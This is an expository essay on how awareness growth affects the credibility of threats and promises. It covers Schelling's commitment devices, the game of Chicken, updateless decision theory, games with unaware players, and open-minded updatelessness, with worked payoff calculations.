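# Credibility of commitments that an agent revises when it conceives something new

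## Commitments, credibility and possibilities not yet conceived

In game theory and decision theory, a commitment is a policy that an agent adopts in advance and that others expect it to follow, even when another act would by then serve it better. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program, and it usually commits in order to influence someone else, called the counterpart. It uses a threat for deterrence, so that the counterpart refrains from something for fear of what would follow. It uses a promise for assurance, so that the counterpart relies on the agent, for example by lending money or shipping goods first. Both work only if they are credible, meaning that the counterpart has good reason to expect the agent to carry them out.

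The usual models of commitment assume that an agent has a complete list of what might happen and is unsure only which item will come true. Real agents think of new things after they commit, such as an option nobody had mentioned, a type of opponent they had never imagined, or an argument about what is fair. An agent that reconsiders its policy when this happens may well choose better, but its counterpart then has reason to wonder whether any of the agent's threats and promises will still hold after it next thinks of something new.

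### Why threats and promises need backing

In the classic treatment of this problem, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that some threats only pass on information: a shop that would match a rival's price cut anyway may as well tell the rival so. A threat is harder to make credible when the agent would have no incentive to carry it out, such as a threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour or to ram a car that will not give way. The agent wants the counterpart to expect the strike, but if the threat fails, striking only adds to the damage. The agent would then rather not strike, and the counterpart can work this out as easily as the agent can. The agent also hopes never to carry out the threat, and the surer the counterpart is of the punishment, the less likely the agent is to have to inflict it.

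Schelling's remedy is for the agent to give up some of its freedom of choice where the counterpart can see it. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" achieves little, since the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

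The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer has no way out of it. If the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to call the bet off, the bargaining continues with the third party instead. Schelling advises leaving as little discretion as possible in threats for the same reason. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like an excuse for not carrying it out, so any room for judgement that the counterpart can see will weaken the threat from the start. On the face of it, an agent that reserves the right to reconsider whenever something new occurs to it has left itself the widest possible loophole.

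An agent may revise even a commitment it made in good faith. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. A counterpart who is certain that the agent is sincere therefore still has to consider whether it will later change its mind.

Promises raise the same difficulty as threats. Schelling explains a corporation's legal right to be sued as the power to make a promise, since without it nobody would lend the company money or sign a contract with it. His other example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both want the promise to hold, but they may find no way of making it hold. The agent owes a promise to the counterpart, who can therefore release the agent from it, whereas a threat loses its force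 if its target can cancel it.

### The game of Chicken

The standard small model of this is the game of Chicken, which Bertrand Russell used in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* to describe the nuclear brinkmanship of his day. Two drivers head toward each other along the middle of a long straight road. Each can dare (keep going) or swerve, and the one who swerves loses.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give the game's payoffs for a driver called Alice. She gets 0, her best result, if she dares and the other driver swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves and the other driver dares, and −10 if they crash. The other driver would also rather swerve than crash.

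Alice's best act depends on what the other driver does. She should dare if he is going to swerve, but if he is certain to dare, she should swerve and take −1 instead of −10. The outcome therefore depends on whose daring is settled first. Suppose Alice wrenches off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see. He can no longer frighten her into swerving, so he has to choose between a small loss and a crash. He swerves, and Alice gets 0. She wins by giving up her ability to swerve, which is the option she would have most wanted if he had dared.

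Schelling describes this manoeuvre with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance". Before a collision, one party may lose the power to prevent it while the other still has it. Someone who commits gives up that power early and visibly, leaving the counterpart with the last chance to avoid disaster. This is dangerous, because Alice gets −10 if the other driver threw out his own wheel a moment earlier or was looking at the radio when she threw out hers. Since the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both drivers are also tempted to commit before they have thought very hard. This worry motivates recent writing on a race to commit.

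### Agents that need no steering wheel to throw away

An updateless agent commits itself without devices outside its own reasoning, such as bets, contracts and missing steering wheels. It follows the policy that was best by its prior (the probabilities it started with), even after it has learned which situation it is in. It chooses that policy from a standpoint called time 0.

The idea comes from Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), who illustrated it with a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. An imaginary being, Omega, who is a very good predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and Omega's predictions are reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an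 average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Paying is therefore the better policy before the toss. After the coin has come up heads, though, paying seems to lose $100 for nothing, since the agent can no longer win the $10,000. The updateless agent still pays. GreaterWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on Dai's proposal, points out that agents following either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand.

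It pays because of the order in which it calculates. In the formal version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out, the agent begins by considering every possible policy *f*, where a policy is a complete table of what to do on each possible input. It scores each one by

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E* of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the weight that the agent gives to that history if it implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how much it values the history. It picks the policy with the highest score. When an input *X* arrives, it looks up the entry for *X* and acts on it. As long as it remembers the table, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

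The agent still responds to what it sees, since the table can prescribe different acts for different observations. In another of Dai's examples, the agent must state the chance of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to name the share of red balls left in the urn, as an ordinary reasoner would. But when the updateless agent judges which policy is best, it also counts the branches that did not come about.

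Suppose an updateless Alice plays Chicken in the form that Macé and colleagues use. Her counterpart moves first, but before he moves he can predict her policy perfectly. If her policy is to swerve whenever she sees him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If her policy is always to dare, he swerves and she gets 0. At time 0 she therefore chooses always to dare. If he dared anyway, she would follow the policy and crash, even though swerving at that point would leave her nine units better off. He foresees this, so he swerves.

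Schelling's requirement that the counterpart see the commitment still applies to an updateless agent, even though the agent hasn't physically bound itself like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The advantage goes to agents that others *know* to be updateless. The counterpart therefore needs to see how the agent decides, which is harder to show than a missing steering wheel.

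### Improbable and unthought-of

An updateless agent's policy can be no better than the set of possibilities the agent had in view at time 0. Philosophers and economists call it "unawareness" when an agent has not conceived of a possibility at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore includes absent-mindedness as well as cases where nobody yet has the concept. Their running example is a conservationist who wants to rid Australia of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, by releasing a moth that may eat it. She considers the chance that the moth will leave the cactus alone, but it does not occur to her that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. When she later sees a moth land on a native plant, that possibility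 occurs to her. Coming to conceive of a possibility that was missing from one's earlier view is called awareness growth.

Giving a possibility a low probability is different from never having conceived it, and for commitments the difference is large. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in a hundred that her counterpart is a driver who dares no matter what she does. Her policy of always daring then has an expected value of −0.1, still much better than the −1 she gets by being someone who swerves. If she meets that driver, she has been unlucky, but her policy already took him into account, so even in the last second before the crash she can agree that it was the right one to choose. But suppose such a driver had never occurred to her. When she meets him and realizes what he is, she learns that her calculation left out a possibility, which gives her a reason to think the policy was a mistake.

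Conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for changing one's probabilities, doesn't help her here. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, shows why with an example. Someone considers three possibilities for the politics of a friend, Jan, and gives probability 3/12 to her being a liberal, 2/12 to her being a centrist and 7/12 to her being a conservative. They then learn that Jan is not a conservative. Under conditionalisation, the new probability of a proposition *X* after learning *E* is the old probability of *X* and *E* together, divided by the old probability of *E*. The old probability that Jan is not a conservative was 5/12, so the probability that she is a liberal becomes 3/12 divided by 5/12, which is 3/5, and the probability that she is a centrist becomes 2/5.

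Next suppose one learns no new fact about Jan but picks up a new concept, "leftist", and with it the thought that Jan might be one. Conditionalisation needs an old probability for that proposition, but there is none, and the probabilities of the original three possibilities already add up to 12/12. Setting the old probability to zero would not help, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero, so no later evidence could raise it. Conditionalisation only redistributes probability among possibilities that already have some, so a new possibility must get its share in some other way.

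One suggestion is to reserve some probability in advance for a "catch-all" hypothesis, "something I have not thought of". One might cut "conservative" to 6/12 and keep 1/12 for whatever else Jan could be, instead of dividing all twelve twelfths among the three headings. The philosopher Chloé de Canson has argued that a rational agent would always reserve some probability in this way. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works as a general model, because giving a probability to *all* the other ways the world might be requires some grasp of what they are, and by assumption the agent has none. They do accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out.

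Even the humbler version, which reserves some probability for a catch-all, doesn't settle what an agent should believe or do once it conceives a new possibility. When "leftist" comes to mind, the agent has to divide the reserved 1/12 between "leftist" and whatever remains unthought of, and the old probabilities don't fix the split. The agent may also decide, on seeing what the new possibility is, that 1/12 was far too little. Choosing a policy is harder still, because the agent can't attach a payoff to a possibility until it knows what the possibility is. Suppose Alice sets aside five per cent for drivers of a kind she has not imagined. If she dares against one of them, she gets −10 if he always dares and 0 if he always swerves. The catch-all can make her more cautious in general, but her policy at time 0 contains no considered instruction for meeting this driver.

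The best-known rule for assigning probabilities after awareness growth is to keep the old ratios. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named it reverse Bayesianism. If *A* and *B* exclude each other and one thought *A* twice as likely as *B* before, one should still think so afterwards. If Jan's being a leftist got 3/15, the old possibilities would shrink to 3/15, 2/15 and 7/15, still in the proportion 3:2:7. The rule doesn't determine the new possibility's own share, so the 3/15 is only an assumption. The objection is that a new idea can justify changing the old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner slip into their best friend's house, on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. Thinking of the party rightly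 makes an affair less likely *relative to* mere friendship, though both were already on the list. A defender of the rule could split the episode into a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios, followed by a separate piece of learning that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to prompt the second step. This seems right, because the friend supplied only the idea and no fact about the partner. Pettigrew also rejects the rule, using different counterexamples, and concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less tightly than our response to new evidence.

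That looseness makes the agent harder for a counterpart to predict. A counterpart who knows the agent's prior, and knows that it conditionalises, can work out how it will respond to any evidence it has already conceived of, but not how it will weigh a possibility that neither of them has conceived yet. Macé and colleagues describe an "open-minded" updateless agent, which, when it conceives such a possibility, switches to the policy it now thinks it should have chosen at time 0. Must a counterpart disbelieve all of that agent's threats and promises, or only some? And could the agent write a pledge that nothing it conceives later would give it cause to revise?

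## Why a plan fixed in advance stops binding when new moves come into view

Game theorists commonly picture a committed player as someone who writes a computer program to play the game for him, starts it and walks away. He can no longer change his mind, so the other players have to respond to the program. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, argue that this picture does not hold for a player who may become aware of new moves, and that the threats it supported are then no longer credible.

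### A threat backed by a program

Their example has two players, A and B. A moves first. She can play down, which ends the game, or across, which lets B choose between down and across. If A plays down, she gets 1 and B gets 3. The argument depends only on the order of the other payoffs. For illustration, each player gets 2 if A plays across and B plays down, and 0 if both play across.

B wants A to play down, so he threatens to answer across with across. If A believes him, she expects 0 from playing across and 1 from playing down, so she plays down. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. A would drop to 0, and B's strategy doesn't affect his payoff because he never gets to move. But if A played across anyway, B would get 0 by carrying out his threat and 2 by abandoning it, so he would abandon it. A can foresee this,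 so she plays across, and B ends up with 2 instead of 3. Rêgo and Halpern compare B's threat to a threat to blow up the world if someone cheats at a game, which does no harm while nobody cheats but is hard to believe once somebody does.

A stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, excludes such threats. It requires each player to make a best response wherever he might have to move, including at points that play never reaches. The only sequential equilibrium of this game has A playing across and B playing down.

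The program makes the threat credible. B writes a program that says "if A plays across, play across", starts it and leaves. A is certain to get 0 if she plays across, so she plays down.

Now suppose B has a third move, up, which he had not thought of when he wrote the program. Rêgo and Halpern point out that B could not have written a program for the whole game, since he did not know the whole game. When he thinks of up, he has to write a new program that takes it into account. Once B can rewrite the program, his threat is no more believable than it was without a program.

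What B writes the second time depends on the payoffs from up. If up gives him 2.5 and A 2, he will play up, and A, if she expects this, will play across. If up gives B only 1, he has no use for it, but while he has the program open he compares all three moves and picks down. The discovery undoes the threat just by giving B an occasion to reconsider. The change can also favour B, by replacing his empty threat with a credible one. If up gives him 2.5 and A 0, he will want to play it in answer to across, and A, if she knows this, will play down.

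### Players with different games in mind

Standard game theory assumes that all the players know the game tree, so an ordinary tree cannot represent a move that one player has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, use a collection of trees instead. The modeller's game contains every move that is really available and records how play changes what each player is aware of. The other games are subjective, and each shows the game as some player sees it at some point. For any position in any of these games, a mapping gives the game that the player about to move believes he is playing and the positions in it where he thinks he might be. A player's subjective game contains only moves that he is aware of, and in it he cannot think that anyone else is aware of a move that he is unaware of himself.

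They illustrate this with a game of the same shape as the one above but with different payoffs. If A plays down, she and B each get 1. If she plays across, B moves next, and she gets 2 if he plays down, which he prefers, and 0 if he plays across. Both players know all the moves, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B has never thought of down and so can only play across. Her expected payoff from playing across is therefore 2(1 − *p*), so she plays across if *p* is below one half and down if it is above. If she had known that B was aware of down, she would have played across whatever the value of *p*, and she would have got 2 and B 3.

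In a standard game, a strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to move. A player who has not conceived of some of the moves cannot make such a plan. Halpern and Rêgo instead use a set of local strategies, one for each game that the player might at some point believe he is playing. They treat the player before and after he becomes aware of a larger game as two separate agents. The earlier agent cannot prepare for the change because he never expects his view to change. When it does, the later agent cannot undo what has already happened, so he can only play as well as possible from there.

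In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each of these agents makes a best response, in the game he believes in, to the local strategies of all the others. Let σ\* be the full set of local strategies. For every player *i*, every game Γ that *i* might take to be real, and every alternative local strategy σ,

EU(*i*, Γ; σ\*) ≥ EU(*i*, Γ; σ\* with σ replacing *i*'s strategy for Γ),

where EU is the payoff that *i* expects if Γ is the true game.

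Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium by combining all the subjective games into one large standard game. A chance move at the start picks which subjective game is played. The large game has a separate player for each pairing of an original player with a game he might believe is being played, and that player gets zero whenever chance picks a different game. The Nash equilibria of the large game correspond one to one with the generalized Nash equilibria of the original game, and the large game always has at least one.

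So players with different views of a game can still settle on mutually consistent strategies, but their threats need not be credible. The example with *p* has another generalized Nash equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*, in which A plays down because even a B who is aware of down would play across. B's bad strategy doesn't lower his payoff because he never has to move.

To exclude cases like this, Rêgo and Halpern extend sequential equilibrium in the same way. Each agent must make a best response at every point where he might have to move, given the game he then believes in and beliefs consistent with the strategies. The gluing proof had to be repaired for this concept, because at a point that play never reaches, a player in the large game could believe that chance had picked somebody else's subjective game. His payoff there is zero whatever he does, so that belief could justify a move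 he would never make in his own game. Rêgo and Halpern therefore let each player assign probability only to positions in the game he believes in, and they show that a generalized sequential equilibrium then always exists too. B's threat fails under this concept because the B who has thought of up is a new agent, who makes a best response from scratch and isn't bound by his earlier self's plan.

A threat that a player would carry out can still fail to deter an opponent who does not know what that player has thought of. In another of Rêgo and Halpern's games, player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 has never thought of a certain move, L. Player 1 plays L without expecting player 2's best reply, and they end up with −10 and −1. If player 1 had known that player 2 was aware of L, she would have chosen differently and both would have got 1.

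A counterpart may also suspect that the other player will think of something new but not know what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a branch that stands for whatever the other player might think of and whose payoffs are only a guess. In the first game, suppose that A assigns probability *q* to B having a new idea, reopening his program and choosing down. Playing across is then worth 2*q* to her, which is more than 1 when *q* is above one half. B's threat can therefore fail before he has had any new idea.

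### Strategies that nobody could have planned

The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed another model of games with unawareness, which generalizes the game tree. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, describe it as a forest. The top tree contains every physically possible move, and the lower trees are copies of it with branches missing. A player's information set is the set of positions where she thinks she might be. When she is at a point in a rich tree, her information set may be in a poorer one, which means that she is unaware of whatever the poorer tree lacks. The information set therefore covers both what she knows and what she can conceive of, whereas Halpern and Rêgo record awareness separately.

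The three economists also rejected equilibrium for such games. They used rationalizability, which keeps the strategies a player could defend while assuming, as far as possible, that the others are rational too. But their model treats advance planning as Halpern and Rêgo's does. At each point the player expects to go on seeing the game as she sees it now, even if the next move will overturn that view. Foo and Schipper therefore say that a strategy cannot be a plan of action made at the start. They define it as a list of what the player would do if she took a given set of positions to be possible. An analyst can write out the whole list, but the player can plan only the part within the trees she is aware of.

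As a shortcut, theorists often reduce a game to a table in which each player picks a complete plan at the outset, and some methods of eliminating bad strategies need only that table. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) shows that the counterpart of one such method, iterated admissibility, also depends on the game tree under unawareness. The tree is needed because it matters what a player is aware of when she comes to move, and a single choice of plan at the start leaves that out.

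### Gaps and abandoned plans

Rêgo and Halpern's argument shows that a player who discovers a move may have to revise his plan, but not that he has to drop the old threat. He can still carry out an instruction he wrote before he knew of the move. B's program had an instruction for the case in which A plays across, and B can still follow it after he thinks of up. Both models guarantee this, because in their basic form no player believes in a move that does not exist. In Foo and Schipper's example, a player who has never thought of going to the middle chooses left in her poorer tree, and thereby goes left in the real tree as well.

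The program has a real gap when play reaches a point it has no instruction for. Suppose the discovery is that A can also move sideways, after which B must choose between acts he has never considered. The instruction "If A plays across, play across" does not cover this case. Somebody has to add an instruction for sideways, but the one for across can stay the same.

The threat fails only if whoever adds the missing instructions also revises the existing ones. In Rêgo and Halpern's argument B does revise them, because he is free to change old instructions while adding new ones and would rather have 2 than 0. On the most charitable reading, they mean that a program that may run out of instructions needs someone available to add more, and the program was meant to remove that person. But a player who had really walked away could not rewrite anything, even if he later thought of something new. His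 program would keep answering across with across, and where it had no instruction it would halt or fall back on a default.

We cannot use the generalized equilibria to decide between these two cases, because they assume separate agents. Halpern and Rêgo impose no link between what a player does before a discovery and what he does after it, because one new move may lead him to change his strategy completely, and they have found no consistency rule that they think should hold in every game. The economist Jing Li does impose such a rule in a similar model. As Halpern and Rêgo describe it, if a player is aware of the same moves of his own at a given point before and after a discovery, he must act the same way there. Under Li's rule, B would keep his instruction for across after discovering sideways, which is A's move, but he could change it after discovering up, which is his own. But the rule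 cannot make an empty threat credible. If B had been free to choose, he would have preferred down to across even with his original moves.

An ordinary player needs the program because he would otherwise deviate at the first chance, so it is natural to assume that he deviates as soon as he can edit it. An updateless agent, which needs no program, is *closed-minded* if it also keeps its policy when its awareness grows. The assumption of separate agents is wrong for a closed-minded agent. If a closed-minded B thinks of up, he still answers across with across, because his policy at time 0 prescribed it.

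A closed-minded B still has no planned response when A plays *sideways*, which is not on his list. He could make a best response to it and leave the rest of his plan unchanged, but then A has a reason to look for unlisted moves that get her what *across* would have got her. He could instead respond as he would to the listed move that *sideways* most resembles, but then he might punish something harmless.

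Foo and Schipper describe how such a misreading can arise in a model where players can have certain delusions. Player 1 makes a move that player 2 cannot conceive of. Player 2 can explain his situation only by supposing that player 1 made some other move and that he himself took an earlier action that he never took. If his policy were to punish that other move, he would punish player 1 for something she had not done.

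How many gaps a policy has depends partly on its wording. "Play across if A plays across" gives B no response to any other move A might think of. "Punish A unless she plays down" covers every other move, so A cannot avoid punishment by inventing a new one. But the broader wording also commits B to punishing moves he has never considered, including one that might have left both players better off. Alice's policy of always daring in Chicken is just as broad, so it applies even to drivers she has never imagined.

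### Whether discoveries run out

If players eventually discovered everything relevant to their game, they could write a plan without gaps. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, studies what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. He calls growth in awareness "discovery" to distinguish it from learning, which only rules possibilities out.

In the first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two things her agent might do, and delegating is better for her whichever he chooses. But the agent has a third option she has never thought of. He takes it and gets 10, while she gets nothing. Both have played rationally, but she now knows that her picture of the game was incomplete. The next time she does the job herself, and after that there is nothing left to discover.

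Schipper calls a game self-confirming if playing it changes nobody's view of it. He proves that repeated play always ends in such a game, since players never lose awareness and his model contains only finitely many games. He defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's awareness stays constant along the path of play, each player acts rationally on that path, and nothing the players observe contradicts their beliefs. He also shows that, from any starting point, some course of rationalizable play leads to a game with such an equilibrium.

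Play can therefore settle around a threat that nobody has tested. Suppose A believes B's threat and plays down every time. B never moves, so A never finds out whether he would carry out the threat, and B has no occasion within the game to discover the move up. This outcome meets all three of Schipper's conditions, because they leave open what happens at points that play does not reach. It fails a stricter version of his equilibrium that allows only rationalizable strategies. Under that version, A works out that B would take 2 over 0 if free to choose, so she plays across. Promises get tested more often, because an agent whose promise works has to keep it each time the counterpart relies on it. New ways of breaking the promise therefore have more chance to come up in play.

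Settled play can also leave players unaware of something that would help them. In another of Schipper's examples, one player has a move that would lead to the best outcome for both. The other player has never conceived of this move, so he sees no reason to bring the game to the point where the first player could use it, and he never learns that it exists.

Sometimes a player gains by causing a discovery. Schipper considers two rounds of a game in which the players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. Player 1 can also opt out, which gives her a payoff of 2 and player 2 nothing, but player 2 does not know that this is possible. She opts out in the first round so that he finds out. In the second round she stays in. He can infer that she expects more than 2 only because he now knows what opting out would have given her. She can get more than 2 only by coordinating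 in the way she prefers, so he goes along with it.

Two of Schipper's assumptions limit what his result implies about commitments. The first is that players discover only what play reveals. A player who instead thinks of a new move between rounds, or hears of one from a friend, can upset a game that had been self-confirming for years. The second is that players can pass through only finitely many games. If there is always something more to think of, the process of discovery may never end.

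## Threats made by an agent that revises its policy

In Rêgo and Halpern's example, B thought of a new move, reconsidered his program by asking which reply to A was now best for him, and dropped his threat. An open-minded updateless agent also reconsiders its policy after a discovery, but it asks which policy it should have adopted at time 0, before it knew what its counterpart would do. Sometimes that is the policy it already has, including the threat. An agent that always reconsiders its policy can therefore still make some credible threats, and the game of Chicken shows when.

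### How an open-minded agent revises

A closed-minded agent is consistent over time, but its plan may rest on a badly incomplete picture of the world. Macé and colleagues point out that the plan can also become impossible to follow. If the agent discovers that the rules forbid an act the plan calls for, it has to improvise, for instance by following the closest policy it can still carry out. An open-minded agent instead revises its prior and judges its policy by the new one.

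The revised prior consists of the probabilities the agent now thinks it should have held at time 0, including one for the new possibility. These probabilities don't take into account anything the agent has observed since then. Suppose Alice sees the other driver dare, which makes her think for the first time of drivers who dare no matter what. She may conclude that she should have given such drivers some probability from the start, but she must set that probability without using the evidence that she seems to be facing one.

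Macé and colleagues don't say how the agent should choose the probability it gives a newly conceived type of counterpart, which depends on its principles for setting priors. In an example that they admit is unrealistic, the agent divides its probability equally among the types it knows of, so when it conceives of a second type, it gives each a probability of one half. A more realistic agent might ask what evolutionary processes could have shaped its counterparts and which strategies those processes tend to produce.

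Their main proposal is called "ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness", or EA-OMU. Each time the agent's awareness grows, it forms its revised prior and switches to whichever available policy has the highest expected value under that prior. A policy is available if it prescribes everything the agent has done so far. So if Alice has already thrown her steering wheel out of the window, nothing she discovers about the other driver will let her swerve. Revision weakens only the commitments that depend on her future decisions.

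### Chicken with two types of driver

In the simplest case, Alice has already thought of everything relevant. As before, the other driver moves first. A normal driver, the kind she has faced so far, predicts her policy perfectly and responds to it. A crazy driver dares whatever her policy is. He may be rational but have unusual preferences. Macé and colleagues also count a driver as crazy if he dares by mistake, or because he wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve.

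Alice does best to dare whenever the other driver swerves, so she only has to decide what to do when he dares. Let *p* be the probability she assigns at time 0 to his being crazy. A policy of daring still gets her 0 against a normal driver but −10 against a crazy one, so its expected value is −10*p*. A policy of swerving gets her −1 against both types, since both then dare. Daring is therefore the better policy when *p* is below 1/10.

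Now suppose that Alice has only ever thought of normal drivers. At time 0 she adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0. If the other driver dares all the same, nothing in her picture of the game explains it, and Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of the crazy type. They count what she is aware of as part of her history, along with what she has seen, so her policy needs an entry for each of three histories:

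- She has seen him swerve and is aware only of the normal type.
- She has seen him dare and is aware only of the normal type.
- She has seen him dare and is aware of both types.

A policy has three letters, one for each history in this order. Under *ddd* she dares in all three. Under *dds* she dares in the first two but swerves if she has seen him dare and has thought of the crazy type. At time 0 she can choose the first two letters but not the last, because she hasn't yet thought of the crazy type. The second history exists only in her original picture of the game, since in this model an actual dare always makes her aware of both types.

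When she reaches the last history, she works out what her policy should have been. The calculation is the same as for the Alice who had thought of everything, except that *p* is now her revised prior on the crazy type, so *ddd* is worth −10*p* and *dds* is worth −1.

| Revised prior on the crazy type | Value of *ddd* | Value of *dds* | What a normal driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Swerves |
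| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Depends on how Alice breaks the tie |
| 0.20 | −2 | −1 | Dares |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Dares |

If *p* is below 1/10, Alice keeps her policy and dares, even though the other driver has already dared. A normal driver would have predicted *ddd* and swerved, so she can infer that this one is crazy and that daring will cause a crash. An agent who simply did what was best from that point on would swerve, however small *p* was. Alice dares because she judges the policy from time 0, where normal drivers are much more likely and daring makes them swerve. A normal driver foresees that she will dare and swerves, in which case Alice never conceives of the crazy type. With *p* in this range, she behaves exactly as a closed-minded agent would.

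If *p* is above 1/10, she switches to *dds*, and a normal driver predicts this as well. He knows that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type, revise her policy and swerve. So her threat does not deter him, and he dares, getting his best result and leaving her with −1.

Whether the threat works therefore depends on a probability that Alice has not yet assigned. At time 0 she can't assure a counterpart that she would give crazy drivers a probability of only five per cent, since she has never thought of them. He has to infer from her habits of thought how she would weigh a new idea. If he knows that she divides probability equally among the types she can think of, he can expect her to assign crazy drivers one half, and he can safely dare. A perfect predictor is assumed to make this inference correctly, but an ordinary counterpart may get it wrong.

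### Exploiting a discovery

A normal driver who dares in order to make Alice revise exploits her open-mindedness. Macé and colleagues call an agent "awareness growth-exploitable" if this can happen for some priors and some type of counterpart. Their definition has two conditions. First, the counterpart's best policy must make the agent aware of something new. Second, if the agent is in fact facing that type of counterpart, the policy it now thinks best must do worse than the one it thought best before. The agent makes both assessments with its new awareness.

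Alice meets both conditions when *p* is above 1/10. The normal driver's best policy is to dare, which makes Alice aware of the crazy type. Against a normal driver, *ddd* would have got her 0, but *dds* gets her −1.

She has good reason to accept this loss, because swerving insures her against crazy drivers. Suppose *p* is 0.2. With probability 0.8 she faces a normal driver and loses 1 by swerving, an expected loss of 0.8. With probability 0.2 she faces a crazy driver and saves 9 by swerving, an expected gain of 1.8. Swerving therefore leaves her better off by 1 on average. Her late discovery does not add to the loss, because an Alice who had known of crazy drivers from the start, and had given them the same probability, would also have swerved, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of her in the same way.

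The example also proves that an updateless policy cannot always have both of the properties people want from it, which are being unexploitable and being the best policy by the agent's revised prior. When *p* is above 1/10, *ddd* is the only unexploitable policy consistent with what Alice chose at time 0, but it isn't the best one by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues define a variant that keeps the old policy whenever revising would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer the version that revises.

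Proponents of revising a policy after a discovery point out that a counterpart can gain only by making the agent aware of something it would have wanted to be aware of at time 0. Ordinary updating is different, because an agent that sees the other driver dare will swerve whatever it thinks of crazy drivers, so anyone can make it back down by going first. Open-minded Alice backs down only if she judges, from the standpoint of time 0, that crazy drivers were likely enough to be worth guarding against. This defence is persuasive as long as she gives the new possibility about the right weight. If she overrates it, the counterpart has led her into a worse policy by making her aware of something true.

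### When a revisable threat still deters

Macé and colleagues assume that a dare always makes Alice think of the crazy type and that every normal driver knows it will. Without these assumptions, her threat works in more cases. The calculations below extend their model by assuming that a normal driver's payoffs mirror Alice's, so he gets 0 if he dares and she swerves, −1 if he swerves and she dares, and −10 if they crash. These payoffs are consistent with his best responses in the model.

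Suppose first that *p* is high enough for Alice to swerve if she thinks of the crazy type, but that a dare makes her think of it only with probability *q*. This is realistic, because a surprising dare can suggest other explanations. Macé and colleagues mention one themselves, that the driver really swerved and her senses deceived her. If she thinks only of that, she has no reason to stop daring. A normal driver who dares then gets 0 with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, so daring is worth −10(1 − *q*) to him. Swerving gives him −1. He dares only if

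−10(1 − *q*) > −1, or *q* > 0.9.

He should dare only if he is more than ninety per cent sure that doing so will give her the right idea. At eighty per cent, daring is worth −2 to him, so he swerves. Her threat deters him even though she would probably have abandoned it if he had dared.

In that case Alice does better than either a closed-minded agent or one that is certain to revise. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.2. All the normal drivers swerve, so she gets 0 against them. Against a crazy driver she swerves in time with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2, which averages −2.8. Her overall expected value is 0.2 × −2.8, or −0.56, compared with −2 if she always dared and −1 if she were certain to revise.

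She can't rely on this advantage, though. A driver who can predict exactly what she will think of knows in each case whether she will revise, so for him *q* is either 0 or 1. A driver who can talk to her can raise *q* by telling her about crazy drivers. He would want to do this only if he expected her to assign crazy drivers a probability above 1/10.

The size of the payoffs matters too. If Alice loses *y* by giving way and *c* in a crash, she revises when *p* is above *y*/*c*. If she lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, she would back down once she gave crazy drivers more than one chance in a hundred. If her counterpart also lost 100 in a crash, he would dare only when *q* was above 0.99. A discovery therefore overturns a threat more easily when the threat would be more harmful for the agent to carry out, but the counterpart needs to be surer of the discovery before he gambles on it.

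Normal drivers may also differ in what they know about Alice. Suppose that only a share *t* of them know that she revises, and would dare her for that reason. The rest take her for closed-minded and swerve. Assume again that any dare makes her think of the crazy type. If she always dares, all the normal drivers swerve, including those who know how she decides, and her expected value is still −10*p*. If she revises and swerves, she loses 1 to every crazy driver and to a share *t* of the normal ones, so her expected value is −[*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]. Revising is the better policy when

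*p* + (1 − *p*)*t* < 10*p*, or *p* > *t*/(9 + *t*).

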